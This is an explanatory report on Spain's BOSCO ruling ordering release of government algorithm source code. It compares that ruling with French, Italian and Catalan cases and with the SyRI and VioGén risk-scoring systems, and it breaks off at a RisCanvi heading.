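# The BOSCO case and access to the source code of government algorithms

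## The BOSCO program and the Supreme Court ruling

BOSCO is a program that the Spanish government runs to check whether a household qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for people Spanish law classes as vulnerable. Electricity suppliers have had to consult it since late 2017. In 2018 Civio, a non-profit newsroom and transparency group in Madrid, asked the government for BOSCO's source code, the instructions written by programmers that let a reader check exactly what a program does. The government refused, and two courts upheld the refusal. *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), issued by Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) and dated 11 September, overturned both rulings and ordered the state to give Civio the code.

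The BOSCO case is about algorithmic transparency, the duty of public bodies to let people learn how the programs behind official decisions work. Freedom-of-information laws give people a right to see what public bodies hold, with exemptions for reasons such as security or intellectual property. Spain's 2013 law applies to material in any format. Spain's Supreme Court was asked whether that right covers the source code of a program that determines who receives a benefit.

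### How BOSCO checks an application

Rodríguez (2026), in *El bono social en energía*, lists four ways to qualify for the discount: a low income, official large-family status, a minimum state pension, or receipt of Spain's minimum income benefit. The income limit rises with household size and with circumstances such as disability. Since late February 2026, the discount has been 35 per cent, or 50 per cent for households classed as severely vulnerable because their income is no more than half the limit for their size. Applicants must also buy their electricity at the regulated price from a supplier that the state authorises to offer it.

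The household applies to its supplier, not the ministry, by sending a form with copies of identity documents, family records and any certificates that support the claim. It also gives the authorities permission to consult its records. A ministerial order of October 2017 sets out the remaining steps. The supplier has five working days to enter the details of the applicant and the other members of the household. BOSCO checks them against government databases, including those of the tax agency and the social security system. Within another five working days, the supplier sees a line stating that the customer "meets" or "does not meet" the requirements, both for the ordinary discount and for the severe category. If the program cannot complete the check, it returns a reason, and the supplier, which has no discretion at any point in the process, rejects the application and passes the reason on.

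This design protects privacy, since a private company gets its answer without seeing the household's tax records. But a customer whom BOSCO finds ineligible is not told why, and can complain to the consumer services only without knowing which condition they did not meet.

BOSCO is a rule-based program that applies conditions set by law and contains nothing learned from data. Every application therefore has a right answer, and someone with the regulations and the code could in principle check whether the program reaches it. On 6 November 2024, Spain's data protection authority found that BOSCO makes automated decisions under Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, meaning decisions about a person that a program produces without an official deciding the individual case. The authority rejected the idea that BOSCO is merely a tool for looking things up.

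The discount reaches far fewer households than it could, though the figures differ by source and date. After a 2016 court ruling, the government tightened the rules and made all existing recipients register again by the end of 2018. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Spain*, an article on the dispute, close to 1.5 million had the discount at that deadline, and half a million applicants had been refused. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE, 2026) compares the same 1.5 million with 2.4 million under the old scheme and an estimated 4.5 million who qualified. In 2019, Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* reported 1.1 million recipients out of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries. The newest figures come from Rodríguez, who reports 1.73 million recipients in December 2025 and estimates from survey data that 4.12 million households met at least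 one of the four criteria. That puts coverage at 41 per cent using the ministry's count of recipients, or 52 per cent using households' own reports.

None of these figures measures the program's mistakes alone. Civio itself blamed the complicated application process and poor information as well as the software, and many eligible households may never have applied. Rodríguez finds the shortfall concentrated in the poorest 30% of households, the people the discount is meant for.

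### The consent error

Civio began to suspect BOSCO after dozens of calls from people who thought they had been wrongly turned down. It later told the Supreme Court of two errors, one affecting widows and the other large families. FSFE describes a widowed pensioner who applied under the income test. BOSCO discarded her application, although her status would have entitled her to the discount even with an income above the limit. The error affecting large families can be traced step by step through the rules.

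A family with a valid large-family certificate qualifies for the ordinary discount regardless of income. The ecological transition ministry (MITECO) confirms in its FAQ page, *Preguntas frecuentes*, that the supplier does not verify such a family's income unless the family may qualify as severely vulnerable. The 2017 order makes the same distinction. Under its general procedure, an application cannot go forward without express consent from every household member over 14 who has legal capacity. The order's next paragraph exempts large families from this procedure unless they seek the severe category.

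Civio alleged that BOSCO required a consent from large families that the rules did not. For example, under the order, a couple with three children who want only the ordinary discount need only their large-family certificate, even if their nineteen-year-old has not signed the form. A program that requires everyone's consent before checking the certificate would block their application.

The code of the lawful program and that of the faulty one might differ only in the order of two tests, and both programs would fit a sentence such as "the program verifies that large families hold a valid certificate". A functional description is a document made up of such sentences, which explain in ordinary language what a program is meant to do. The ministry gave Civio one of these, a "functional analysis", and a set of test cases that listed the situations an applicant might be in and the program's response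 to each. Civio could find the errors by reading these documents because, by its account, the mistakes were in the design.

Such documents will not show mistakes a programmer made in coding a correct design, how the program treats an applicant whose situation the listed tests do not cover, or later changes to the code. Those changes matter because, by Rodríguez's count, ten pieces of legislation have amended the 2017 scheme, and some of them altered who counts as vulnerable. Civio therefore argued in *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* that it needed the code to confirm or rule out further errors.

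No court has established the two errors as fact. The judge at first instance called the allegation unfounded, reasoning that the two documents already showed how the program worked and that it worked correctly. The Supreme Court does not review findings of fact in this type of appeal, and it recorded Civio's allegation without ruling on it. Electricity suppliers may instead have caused some of the problems. In February 2019 the competition authority, the CNMC, received a complaint that suppliers were obstructing applications from large families. A family unexpectedly asked for signatures cannot tell whether the demand comes from the supplier or the program.

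### Seven years of litigation

Civio filed its request on 17 September 2018. It asked for the technical specification, the test results, the source code of the version then in use, and anything else that would explain how BOSCO worked. The ministry never replied, which counts as a refusal, and Civio complained to the Transparency Council, Spain's freedom-of-information authority. Before the Council, the ministry argued, among other things, that source code was not public information because it was neither "content" nor a "document". On 18 February 2019, the Council granted access to everything except the source code. It rejected the ministry's security objection because the ministry had offered almost no arguments for it, but accepted that intellectual property protected the code.

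Civio went to court that June. In *Fighting for Algorithmic Transparency in Spain*, Civio member Cabo (2020) explained that the organization changed tactics because obtaining data and explaining it to the public was no longer enough to monitor institutions that used secret algorithms.

A central administrative court dismissed the claim on 30 December 2021, and the National High Court dismissed the appeal on 30 April 2024. Both courts added security to copyright as a reason to refuse access, relying on two expert reports from within the government. In one, the head of the IT unit that runs BOSCO warned that an attacker who studied the code might discover a "zero-day" flaw, one that nobody has yet found or fixed, and could then read applicants' data, break into other databases, mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's machines or use its name for phishing. Civio replied in *The Spanish National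 Court again rejects opening the source code* that properly written code would not contain the credentials BOSCO uses to enter other systems. By then Civio's legal costs from the two defeats had reached 3,500 euros.

The Transparency Council meanwhile changed its position. In January and September 2024, it supported access to public bodies' algorithms in decisions on other requests. It withdrew as a party when the BOSCO case reached the Supreme Court, leaving the State Attorney to defend the refusal alone. The court held a public hearing on 8 July 2025 and voted on 9 September.

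### Copyright and security

Spanish law excludes statutes, regulations and official acts from copyright. Civio argued that this exclusion covered BOSCO's code, because the code translates the rules into a formula that actually governs each application. The Tribunal Supremo sided with the state. It held that BOSCO is a tool suppliers use to check conditions set elsewhere in law, not a regulation or an administrative act, and that copyright protects computer programs as it does other works. Civio itself had accepted at the hearing that copyright applied.

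That did not decide the case, because under the transparency law an exemption has to be justified and proportionate, and the authority has to weigh it against any overriding interest in access. The judges therefore considered the purposes of copyright, which grants a temporary monopoly to reward creators and let investors recover their costs. They reasoned that these purposes are much weaker when a public administration writes the program itself because electricity legislation requires it to, for a public task and outside any competitive market. The risk of somebody exploiting the code without permission was not enough on its own to refuse access, and the court said conditions could reduce it, such as a ban on passing the code on or using it for other purposes, a warning about liability, a signed undertaking, or a duty of confidentiality.

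The security argument was harder to reject because the Supreme Court had to accept as fact that disclosure creates some risk. It could still review what the lower courts had concluded from that fact, and it found that the National High Court had not weighed the risk against anything. In one of the state's own reports, Spain's National Cryptologic Centre had written that revealing source code increases the severity of vulnerabilities in *any* application. The judges replied that, if so, the risk comes with all code, and refusing access on that ground alone would make the security exemption absolute and leave nothing of the right of access to programs. An authority relying on security has to explain what is particularly dangerous about the program in question. The court thought that the state had not characterised the risks of BOSCO well enough, and that they were confined to one narrow operation,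 which the State Attorney himself described as merely auxiliary.

The court added that openness may improve security, because officials who expect outsiders to read their code have a reason to write it carefully, and those readers may find flaws in time for them to be fixed. As a precedent it cited Radar COVID, the contact-tracing app whose code the Spanish government published during the pandemic. This part of the reasoning is weaker. The benefit the judges described is as hypothetical as the risk, and Radar COVID shows that a government can publish sensitive code, but not that a program linked to tax records is equally safe to open. The ruling does not depend on this argument, however, because the court's point about risks common to all code would stand even if openness did nothing for security.

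The court found that BOSCO's source code contains no personal data. Applicants' details are in the databases that BOSCO consults, and Civio had not requested those. The court treated the danger of a break-in as part of the security risk, not as a separate ground for refusal.

### Why access prevailed

The state's strongest argument was that nobody needs the code to challenge a refusal. The conditions for the discount are in published law, and a rejected applicant can win by showing that she meets them, however the program went wrong. Both lower courts had accepted a version of this argument, treating BOSCO as one step in a procedure whose outcome could still be challenged in the ordinary way.

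The Supreme Court's answer starts from the lack of reasons given to applicants. An applicant who sees only "does not meet" will struggle to write an effective complaint, and many will not suspect a mistake. A program also repeats the same mistake in every similar application, which the judges called a "multiplier effect". Individual appeals are a poor way to find such mistakes. Spanish law requires authorities to give reasons for their decisions, and the court held that this applies to automated decisions too. When a program makes the decision, the reasons are in the parameters written into its code. This is in some tension with the finding that the code is not an administrative act, but the two are compatible because the code may contain the reasons for a decision without being the decision itself.

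The court had two further reasons to favour access. The discount is a social right, meant to protect people in a weak position from energy poverty, so errors do serious harm. There was also no independent authority to verify that programs of this kind work properly, so apart from lawsuits, people could scrutinise them only with access to the algorithm or code. For all these reasons, the court concluded that a functional explanation was not enough for BOSCO. Without the code, nobody could check "with exactness and detail" that the program's instructions follow the law.

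### The limits of the ruling

The court said that authorities using automated systems, above all to grant social rights, owe the public information about how those systems work, and that this "may require, on occasion" access to the source code. Access to code is thus one way of meeting a general duty to inform, and whether a particular case calls for it depends on weighing the interests again. The judges also observed that the EU's data protection regulation, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, does not require authorities to hand over code, but does not rule it out. Civio celebrated the judgment and described its reach more broadly than the court did, saying it now applies to "any, any algorithm or programme" that public administrations use and that affects citizens.

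The order declares that Civio has a right of access to BOSCO's code and requires the administration to provide it, but does not require the state to publish anything. In its reasoning, the court gave the confidentiality terms as examples of possible safeguards, without imposing them. The court also took into account Civio's role as a watchdog, and found that it met the conditions under which the European Court of Human Rights recognises a right to official information. The judges stressed that Spanish law is more generous and lets anyone apply without giving reasons. A company or an individual could therefore make the same request, though a court might weigh the competing interests differently.

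The court called access to information a constitutional right that people can enforce against public authorities and that cannot be separated from democracy, but it did not call it a fundamental right. The right of access therefore lacks the special protection that Spain gives fundamental rights, which includes a direct complaint to the Constitutional Court. The court's argument from the lack of a supervisor also depends on the regulatory situation "as it is at present", in the judges' words. If Spain gave an independent body the power to inspect programs like BOSCO, a future government could argue that the public has less need for the code.

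## Orders to release code in France, Italy and Catalonia

More than nine years before the BOSCO judgment, a French court ordered the state to hand over the source code of a public program. In May 2014, an economics student who was helping to build OpenFisca, a program that models taxes and benefits, asked the tax administration for the code of its online income tax simulator. CADA, the French commission that advises on access to documents, supported his request, but the administration ignored its opinion. On 10 March 2016, the Tribunal administratif de Paris (2016) ordered the administration to release the code within two months.

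The finance ministry had argued that the 1978 access law did not cover source code, because the law applied only to finished documents and software changes constantly. The judges answered that each version of a program is a finished document. The ministry also cited EU rules on the reuse of public data, which exclude computer programs from their definition of a document, but those rules do not alter national rights of access. The 1978 law listed the documents that public bodies could withhold, and source code was not on the list. The judges did not have to consider any security or copyright objections. As in the BOSCO case, the person who requested the code won access for himself but could not make the state publish it.

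### The Digital Republic Law

France's Digital Republic Law of October 2016 lists source code among the administrative documents that people may request. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), an official commentary on a later case about university admissions, this confirmed how CADA already interpreted the 1978 law. Public bodies must publish such documents or give them to anyone who asks, unless an exemption applies, such as the one protecting the security of public information systems.

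The law also requires a public body that bases a decision about someone wholly or partly on an algorithm to say so in the decision. If the person asks, the body must explain intelligibly how far and in what way the algorithm contributed, which data it processed and where they came from, which parameters it applied to the case and with what weights, and what operations it carried out. All but the smallest bodies must also publish online the rules of the main algorithms behind such decisions.

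A household that BOSCO rejects receives none of this information. Under the French rules it could learn, for example, that the program had rejected its application because a signature was missing. But the explanation would come from the authority itself and cover only one case, so it could not replace access to the code.

### Admission Post-Bac

The first big test of these ideas concerned Admission Post-Bac, the national system that allocated university places from 2011. Selective courses ranked their own applicants. For other courses with more applicants than places, the program ranked people by school region, then by the order in which they had listed their choices, then by family situation, and drew lots to break any remaining ties.

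In March 2016, Droits des lycéens, a secondary school pupils' rights association, asked the education ministry what criteria it used and on what legal basis. The association threatened legal action if the ministry did not publish the algorithm. Café pédagogique (2016) reported that the ministry had released an outline by early June. CADA sided with the association that month, and in October the ministry sent it the source code for the oversubscribed courses, without explanatory comments. The code was printed on paper, as a deputy pointed out in a question to the Assemblée nationale, so it had to be typed or scanned into a computer before anyone could run it.

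In August 2017, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, found that Admission Post-Bac broke the law by leaving the allocation entirely to a program. Candidates who contested the result had received a standard letter with no information about the algorithm. Parliament replaced the system with Parcoursup in March 2018.

### The two layers of Parcoursup

Candidates on Parcoursup submit up to ten choices, in no order of preference. At each institution, a panel examines and ranks the applications for a course. Selective courses may reject candidates, while an oversubscribed non-selective course can only put them on a waiting list. The national platform then uses each ranking to set the order of offers, applying minimum shares for scholarship holders and maximum shares for candidates from outside the region. A scholarship holder may therefore receive an offer before someone the university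 ranked higher. When a candidate declines a place, the platform offers it to the next person in line.

The ministry published the code for this national matching on 21 May 2018. The code shows how a place passes from one candidate to another, but not why a university preferred one of them. Senator Jacques Grosperrin had already written in January 2018 that the national code would be of very limited interest and that the universities' own methods raised the real question.

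Those methods often begin with a spreadsheet that the ministry supplies. Half of all courses used it in 2019. Each course sets weights for school marks. The panel can also consider a form from the applicant's teachers, and it must add its own assessment after reading the file. The weights can decide who comes first. Suppose one applicant has 16 out of 20 in mathematics and 10 in French, and another has 12 and 15. With equal weights, the second applicant leads by 13.5 to 13. If mathematics counts three times as much as French, the first leads by 14.5 to 12.75.

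Parcoursup's ethics committee objected to calling these spreadsheets "local algorithms". It argued that they only produce a preliminary ranking, because the law requires panels to examine every application individually.

### The UNEF litigation

The 2018 law that created Parcoursup exempted the panels from the algorithm duties in the Digital Republic Law, to protect the secrecy of their deliberations. Once the university had decided, a candidate could ask for the criteria it had used and the academic reasons for its decision. The law did not mention requests from anyone else. UNEF, a national student union, asked the University of the Antilles for its ranking algorithms and their source code, and received no answer.

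The Tribunal administratif de la Guadeloupe (2019) ruled for the union on 4 February. It held that the special rule covered only requests from candidates and online publication, so a third party such as UNEF kept the ordinary right to request documents. It also found that disclosure would not breach the secrecy of deliberations, because the union would learn which criteria the panels used and how they weighted them, not what they thought of any applicant. The university had a month to deliver the files in a format compatible with its own, or pay 100 euros for each day of delay.

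The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, annulled this judgment on 12 June 2019. It concluded from the parliamentary debates that the legislature had meant to replace the ordinary right of access altogether. Only candidates could obtain information, and only about the examination of their own applications. Universities could still choose to publish their methods. CADA had read the law the same way that January, though it said it deplored the result.

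UNEF then challenged the law itself as unconstitutional. In a parallel case about the University of La Réunion, the Conseil d'État (2020) referred the question to the Conseil constitutionnel, which decides whether French statutes comply with the constitution. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020) relies on Article 15 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which lets society ask every public official to account for their administration. The Conseil held that this article guarantees access to administrative documents, and that parliament may limit the right only for good reason and in proportion to that reason.

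Most of the restriction passed that test. The Council accepted that secrecy protects the panels' independence, and noted that a university may not base an admission decision on an algorithm alone. Candidates could also see each course's general criteria before applying. But the Council found it disproportionate to keep the criteria from third parties after the admissions round had ended. It therefore upheld the law on condition that every institution publish, once the round is over, the criteria it used to examine applications and the extent to which it used an algorithm. Institutions may do this in a report and must respect the candidates' privacy.

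Both sides claimed victory. The union UNEF announced the end of secrecy in its press release *Parcoursup* (2020). In the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur's *Parcoursup* (2020), the minister, Frédérique Vidal, welcomed a decision that validated the procedure. The ministry was closer to the truth about the code, because a report on criteria is a functional description. A later ruling left the algorithms themselves and their source code outside the duty to publish, and the ministry told the Assemblée nationale that this settled the matter.

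The Constitutional Council's reasoning would not easily transfer to BOSCO, because it protected human deliberations and BOSCO rejects households without any. The two courts also disagree about the effects of secrecy. The French judges held that withholding documents about an algorithm does not stop a rejected candidate from appealing effectively, whereas the Spanish judges thought that people who cannot see how a program works will often fail to notice its mistakes.

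### How much of Parcoursup is open

In March 2018, President Macron promised that the state would publish the code of its algorithms by default, starting with Parcoursup's. In February 2020, France's Court of Auditors reported on the ministry's progress, after obtaining much of the unpublished code and counting it.

| Language | Published lines | Unpublished lines |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 8,420 | 2,911 |
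| SQL | 259 | 858,493 |
| Total | 8,679 | 861,404 |

The ministry had published only about 1 per cent of the lines of code. This figure overstates the secrecy, because the ministry had released roughly three quarters of the Java code the auditors counted, and the matching rules are written in Java. The SQL code, which structures and queries the database, stayed almost entirely closed. The auditors did not consider the unpublished code trivial. It included the code through which the platform works with the panels and the regional education authorities, and they urged the ministry to publish more about the panels' tools in particular.

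Access also allowed the auditors to find an error in Parcoursup's calculator for estimating whether a candidate would receive a student grant. The calculator left out one of the official criteria, the distance between the student's home and the course. More than 600,000 candidates in 2019 had supplied the data it needed. Civio suspected the same kind of error in BOSCO, though Parcoursup's calculator gave only an estimate.

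An outsider would have learned little from the code alone. The database had about 12,000 variables, 82 per cent of which had no explanatory comment, and the auditors relied on the head of the IT team to interpret it because nobody else knew the whole system. The ministry told them it could not publish more because of security flaws and gaps in the documentation. The auditors replied that rewriting and documenting the application would make wider publication possible.

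Another association, Ouvre-boîte, asked in June 2020 for the complete code to be put online. CADA supported the request in January 2022. According to *Vulnérabilités et manque de transparence de Parcoursup*, a question to the government from the deputy Philippe Latombe, CADA would have let the ministry black out only the fragments that describe its security measures, and only temporarily. The ministry answered in court that the code contained many vulnerabilities, which would take several years to fix. On 2 November 2023, the Tribunal administratif de Paris (2023) dismissed the association's claim. It relied on advice from the ministry's outside cybersecurity contractor, and held that publication would expose the program's weaknesses.

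The court reached this result in a single paragraph, without weighing the public interest in the code against the risk or discussing CADA's proposal for partial release. Its decision also rewards poor maintenance, since a ministry with badly secured software has a better reason for secrecy than one that has repaired it. In March 2024, the ministry assured Latombe that regular audits showed a "correct" level of security. It added that everything affecting admissions was already public, and that the rest mainly concerned connections with other information systems.

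That assurance does not cover the universities' rankings, and the 2018 complaint about these persists. In *Mission flash sur Parcoursup*, a parliamentary report dated 17 February, Courbon and Gumbs (2026) found that most panels use automated tools and that how these tools apply the selection criteria is still not transparent enough. The two deputies called for universities to disclose the criteria their panels use. About 980,000 people registered on the platform in 2025.

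### Teachers in Italy and examiners in Catalonia

After a school reform in 2015, Italy's education ministry used a program to assign posts to teachers transferring between provinces, and a teachers' union asked for the source code. The ministry instead supplied a description in ordinary Italian. In judgment 3769 of 2017, the administrative court for Lazio, the region around Rome, held that such a description does not give the same knowledge as the code, and granted the union access. Copyright did not prevent this, because the union wanted to read the program, not exploit it commercially.

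The Lazio court granted access to the code because it treated the software as an administrative act in digital form. On this view, the authority makes its decision through the program, so the people affected can inspect it as they could a written decision. Spain's Supreme Court refused to treat BOSCO this way and regarded it as a mere tool. It could still rule for Civio because anyone can use the Spanish transparency law, whether or not the software counts as an administrative act. The Italian union relied on an older law on administrative documents, which requires applicants to show an interest of their own. The Italian view would still have helped Civio, since official acts have no copyright in Spain.

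Two years later, Italy's Council of State considered the assignments themselves. In judgment 2270 of 2019, it required such an algorithm to be knowable, including who wrote it, how it reaches a decision, and what data and priorities it uses. The technical formula must come with an explanation that translates it into a legal rule people can understand. Judgment 8472 of the same year extended the principle to software from private companies, which cannot claim confidentiality once they have put their products at the service of public authority. In the later judgment, the judges described the use of algorithms as a way of organising a procedure, which is closer to the Spanish view of an algorithm as a tool than to the Lazio court's view of it as a digital act. Neither judgment makes releasing source code the only way to meet the requirement.

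Spain had its own precedent. In 2016, Catalonia's access commission, GAIP, granted access to the algorithm that picks examiners for the university entrance exam. It granted access to the source code in 2017, more than a year before Civio sent its request to the national government. GAIP applies Catalan law, and its decisions do not bind the national Transparency Council, which refused access to BOSCO's source code in 2019.

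### What was new in the BOSCO judgment

Public bodies had therefore had to release source code before BOSCO, even within Spain. In earlier cases, judges had also found plain-language descriptions insufficient and refused to treat copyright as decisive. The right to request code had been in French statute since 2016.

Unlike these earlier orders, the BOSCO order came from a supreme court. The orders in Paris and Lazio came from courts of first instance, and GAIP is an administrative commission. The highest French and Italian courts had required published criteria or knowable rules but had not ordered the release of source code. Spain's Supreme Court ordered it for a program that controls access to a social benefit, after accepting that disclosure carries some risk. Its judgment has no direct force in other countries, and as FSFE observes, European courts have no common position. Dutch judges,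 for example, let their parliament withhold the code of Debat Direct, an app for watching its debates, although the app makes no decisions about people.

The Spanish judgment and the 2023 Paris decision differ most clearly on security, partly because the evidence differed. The Spanish state had relied largely on dangers common to all software, while the French ministry produced advice about weaknesses in Parcoursup itself. A Spanish ministry with similar advice would have a much stronger case for refusal than the ministry responsible for BOSCO had. It would still have to explain why it could not give the code to a single applicant under a duty of confidentiality. That solution was of no use to Ouvre-boîte, which had asked for the code to be published.

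## SyRI, VioGén and RisCanvi, three systems that score risk

Anyone who reads BOSCO's code can compare its instructions with the regulations it is supposed to apply. A risk score is a number or level that estimates how likely a person is to do or suffer something, and it can seldom be checked against the law in this way. No Spanish law specifies how much a husband's suicide threat should add to the estimate of danger to his wife. Statisticians derive that weight from earlier cases, or experts choose it. A program may apply the weight exactly as intended and still misjudge many of the people it scores. Detecting these errors requires data on what later happened to those people, broken down by group.

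Authorities also defend the secrecy of risk scores by arguing that people who know how a system scores them will change their behaviour or their answers to escape it. This gaming objection would make little sense for BOSCO, whose conditions are public, but the Dutch state relied on it to keep the workings of SyRI secret even from judges.

### How SyRI flagged people

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, linked the records of Dutch public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour-law fraud. Bodies such as municipalities, the tax administration and the benefit agencies could set up a joint project and ask the social affairs minister to run it. The rules allowed the use of 17 categories of data, including data on work, taxes, housing, debts and benefits.

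The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how a SyRI project worked. A foundation that handles data for the benefit system replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. It ran the linked records through a risk model that gave points for each warning sign, more for rarer ones, and flagged cases that reached a cut-off. The foundation then restored the identities in the flagged cases and passed those records to analysts at the social affairs inspectorate. If the analysts thought a case worth investigating, the minister sent a "risk report" to the agencies in the project. The minister could keep the report on a register for two years, and nobody had a duty to tell the person concerned.

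The government gave parliament a few examples of warning signs, such as a person with several lock-up garages registering several vehicles within a short time. It refused to disclose the signs SyRI actually used, the model that combined them, or the data used in each project. At the end of 2016, a coalition of civil society groups filed a freedom-of-information request, which the ministry partly granted. The coalition said the documents explained little or nothing about how the system worked, according to Wieringa's *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability* (2023). The coalition sued in March 2018.

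### Secrecy and the right to private life

On 5 February 2020, the Hague judges held that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. They accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate and pressing aim. But an intrusion into private life must also be proportionate to its aim, and the state had not given the judges enough information to tell whether this one was.

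The state maintained that SyRI merely compared existing facts using a "simple decision tree". The Hague District Court replied that it could not assess this description because the state had withheld the model and offered no other verifiable information. It also found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report without knowing what had produced it. The state had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, which raised the danger that the model would treat poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. The judges could not establish whether the state had dealt with that danger. Analysts reviewed each flag, but this did not reassure the judges because the analysts' method was also secret.

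Spain's Supreme Court recognised a right to information and asked whether the state had good reasons to refuse it. The Dutch judges were reviewing an intrusion that the state had to justify, so its refusal to disclose the model counted against it. Their reasoning left room for remedies other than publication, because they objected to secrecy "without further legal safeguards to compensate". The law provided for no independent body to examine a project before it began, so the agencies that wanted the data decided for themselves whether they needed it.

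The coalition had also asked for the risk models from two projects. The court refused because the coalition could seek them in the administrative courts and because the law's invalidity did not oblige the state to disclose anything. The state did not appeal, and SyRI ended with its model still secret. The results that became public were discouraging. Of the five projects that Wieringa traces, the one in Eindhoven had to work around the system for half of its investigation and did not use it for the other half. In Capelle aan den IJssel, SyRI revealed nothing that officials had not found by other means, and they pursued none of its leads.

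### What Dutch law allows now

The judgment struck down the rules on SyRI but left public bodies with a general power to exchange data to combat fraud. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction*, an investigation with the broadcaster VPRO Argos, found that agencies had kept profiling dozens of poor neighbourhoods in much the same way. The reporters began with an information request to the city of Utrecht. The documents they obtained listed risk indicators, including having a partner abroad and being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare. The state had withheld this kind of list from the judges in the SyRI case. The social affairs minister, Carola Schouten, responded to the investigation by announcing an external review.

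A newer law, the Data Processing by Partnerships Act (WGS), regulates data sharing in other areas. It took effect on 1 March 2025 and covers four existing partnerships on matters such as organised crime, money laundering and complex care and safety cases (Government of the Netherlands, *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act*, 2024). Computable reported that the FNV trade union and the national clients' council, which had both opposed SyRI, feared the law would lead to new benefits scandals. The data protection authority objected to several drafts.

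The *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (Staatsblad, 2024) addresses several of the Hague court's complaints. A partnership that analyses data automatically must explain to the public the patterns and indicators it uses "or other underlying logic". It may not use algorithms whose results people cannot trace and check, and a human must review a result before it leaves the partnership. Regular privacy audits go to the data protection authority. The law does not give outsiders the code, and the word "or" may let a partnership describe its logic in general terms without listing its indicators. Still, parliament has required some public explanation from bodies that pursue organised criminals, who have more reason and more means to game a system than most benefit claimants.

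### How VioGén scores danger

VioGén is the Spanish interior ministry's system for tracking cases of violence against women by current or former partners. It has operated since 2007 everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. The fullest outside account of it is *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms.

In the version of VioGén that Eticas examined, when a woman reported her partner, a police officer marked each of 35 indicators on a form as present or absent. They included the use of weapons, death threats, extreme jealousy and the man's suicidal thoughts. The program added up the weights of the indicators present and converted the total into one of five levels: "unappreciated", low, medium, high or extreme. Its developers published the cut-offs for the preceding version of the form, on which a total of 21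 meant low risk and 22 meant medium. The level determined what protection the woman received and how often the police reassessed her case, from every 60 days at low risk to within 72 hours at extreme risk.

Officers could raise the risk level VioGén assigned but not lower it. They left it unchanged in 95 per cent of cases, according to a 2014 study that both Eticas and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* rely on. Eticas concluded that VioGén was in practice an automated system. However, the figure is old and doesn't show whether officers deferred to the program or agreed with it.

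*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (The Star, 2024, reprinted from the New York Times) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated at low risk in Madrid in 2022. The police accepted the rating and sent her home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later.

The ministry introduced VioGén 2 in October 2024, and a new police protocol for it came into force on 1 July 2025, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025) from Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy. The new version has additional indicators, recalibrated algorithms and more connections to other databases. It also drops the "unappreciated" level, as El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* reported, so every woman now receives at least a low rating. The Madrid regional government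 has asked for a review of the questionnaires, saying that three of the last four women allegedly killed by partners or former partners in the region since October 2025 had a low-risk rating.

### What the tests of VioGén can prove

Such cases are weaker evidence against the score than they seem, because most women receive low ratings. In 2021, 87 per cent of active cases were in the bottom two levels. If women in the top three levels were five times as likely to be killed as the others, the bottom two levels would still account for 57 per cent of the killings, because so many more women are in them. Judging the score requires comparing how often women at each level are harmed, while taking into account that the police protect some of them better than others.

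VioGén's developers have made such comparisons. To set the weights for an earlier form, they followed 3,907 cases from late 2015 until April 2016, using 60 per cent to build the model and the rest to test it. They wanted the lowest cut-off to miss few dangerous cases, even if that meant false alarms, but they also wanted the number of women at each level to suit the resources available for protection. Someone reading the code would see the resulting cut-offs but not that police budgets had influenced them.

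In 2019 the ministry added a second scale, for the risk of homicide. The developers reported that it flagged 84 per cent of the cases that ended in a killing and wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the others. Of the flagged cases, 19 per cent were homicides. These figures imply that about a tenth of the cases studied were homicides, a far higher share than among the cases reported to police. In the first half of 2021, Spain recorded 21 such killings and 70,723 reports of partner violence, or about 3 killings for every 10,000 reports. At that rate, the scale would flag about 4,000 of every 10,000 women who reported violence, and two or three of those flagged would be killed. The scale may still help the police set priorities, but a flag alone is weak evidence that a particular woman will be killed.

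Eticas objected that most of this research came from people who had helped develop VioGén or had ties to the ministry or the police. In 2018 it offered to audit the system from within, confidentially and for free. The ministry did not take up the offer, as the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* also reported, and did not give Eticas access to the original data.

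Eticas therefore carried out an external audit without the ministry's help. It used judicial records of women killed by partners or former partners between 2009 and 2019 in the regions where VioGén operates. Of roughly 470 victims, 126 had reported the man to the police. Eticas did not have the women's risk scores, so it used protection orders as a stand-in. Of the 126 women, 71 had no order, and Eticas counted these as cases where the system had missed the danger. Among victims with children, 48 per cent had an order, compared with 29 per cent of those without children.

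Eticas concluded from this that VioGén systematically gave lower scores to women without children, but the evidence does not support so strong a claim. Judges grant protection orders, and they consider more than the police score. Only 21 of the victims had no children, and on a standard statistical test a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in ten. The audit covered only women who were killed, so it had no data on false alarms. Nearly all the deaths came before the homicide scale existed. Eticas acknowledged that its data reflected the whole system, including the judge's decision, and that it would need the original database to generalise.

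Eticas's interviews with 31 survivors are more useful, although it recruited them through a foundation that supports victims and did not claim they were representative. More than 80 per cent described problems with the questionnaire, and 35 per cent had never learned their risk level. Many had answered while in shock, and one had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. Another said that police in one city had refused her complaint, but police in a second city accepted it and VioGén rated her at high risk. Even a perfect copy of the code would not reveal these problems, because the errors are in the answers entered into the system.

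### RisCanvi and decisions about prisoners

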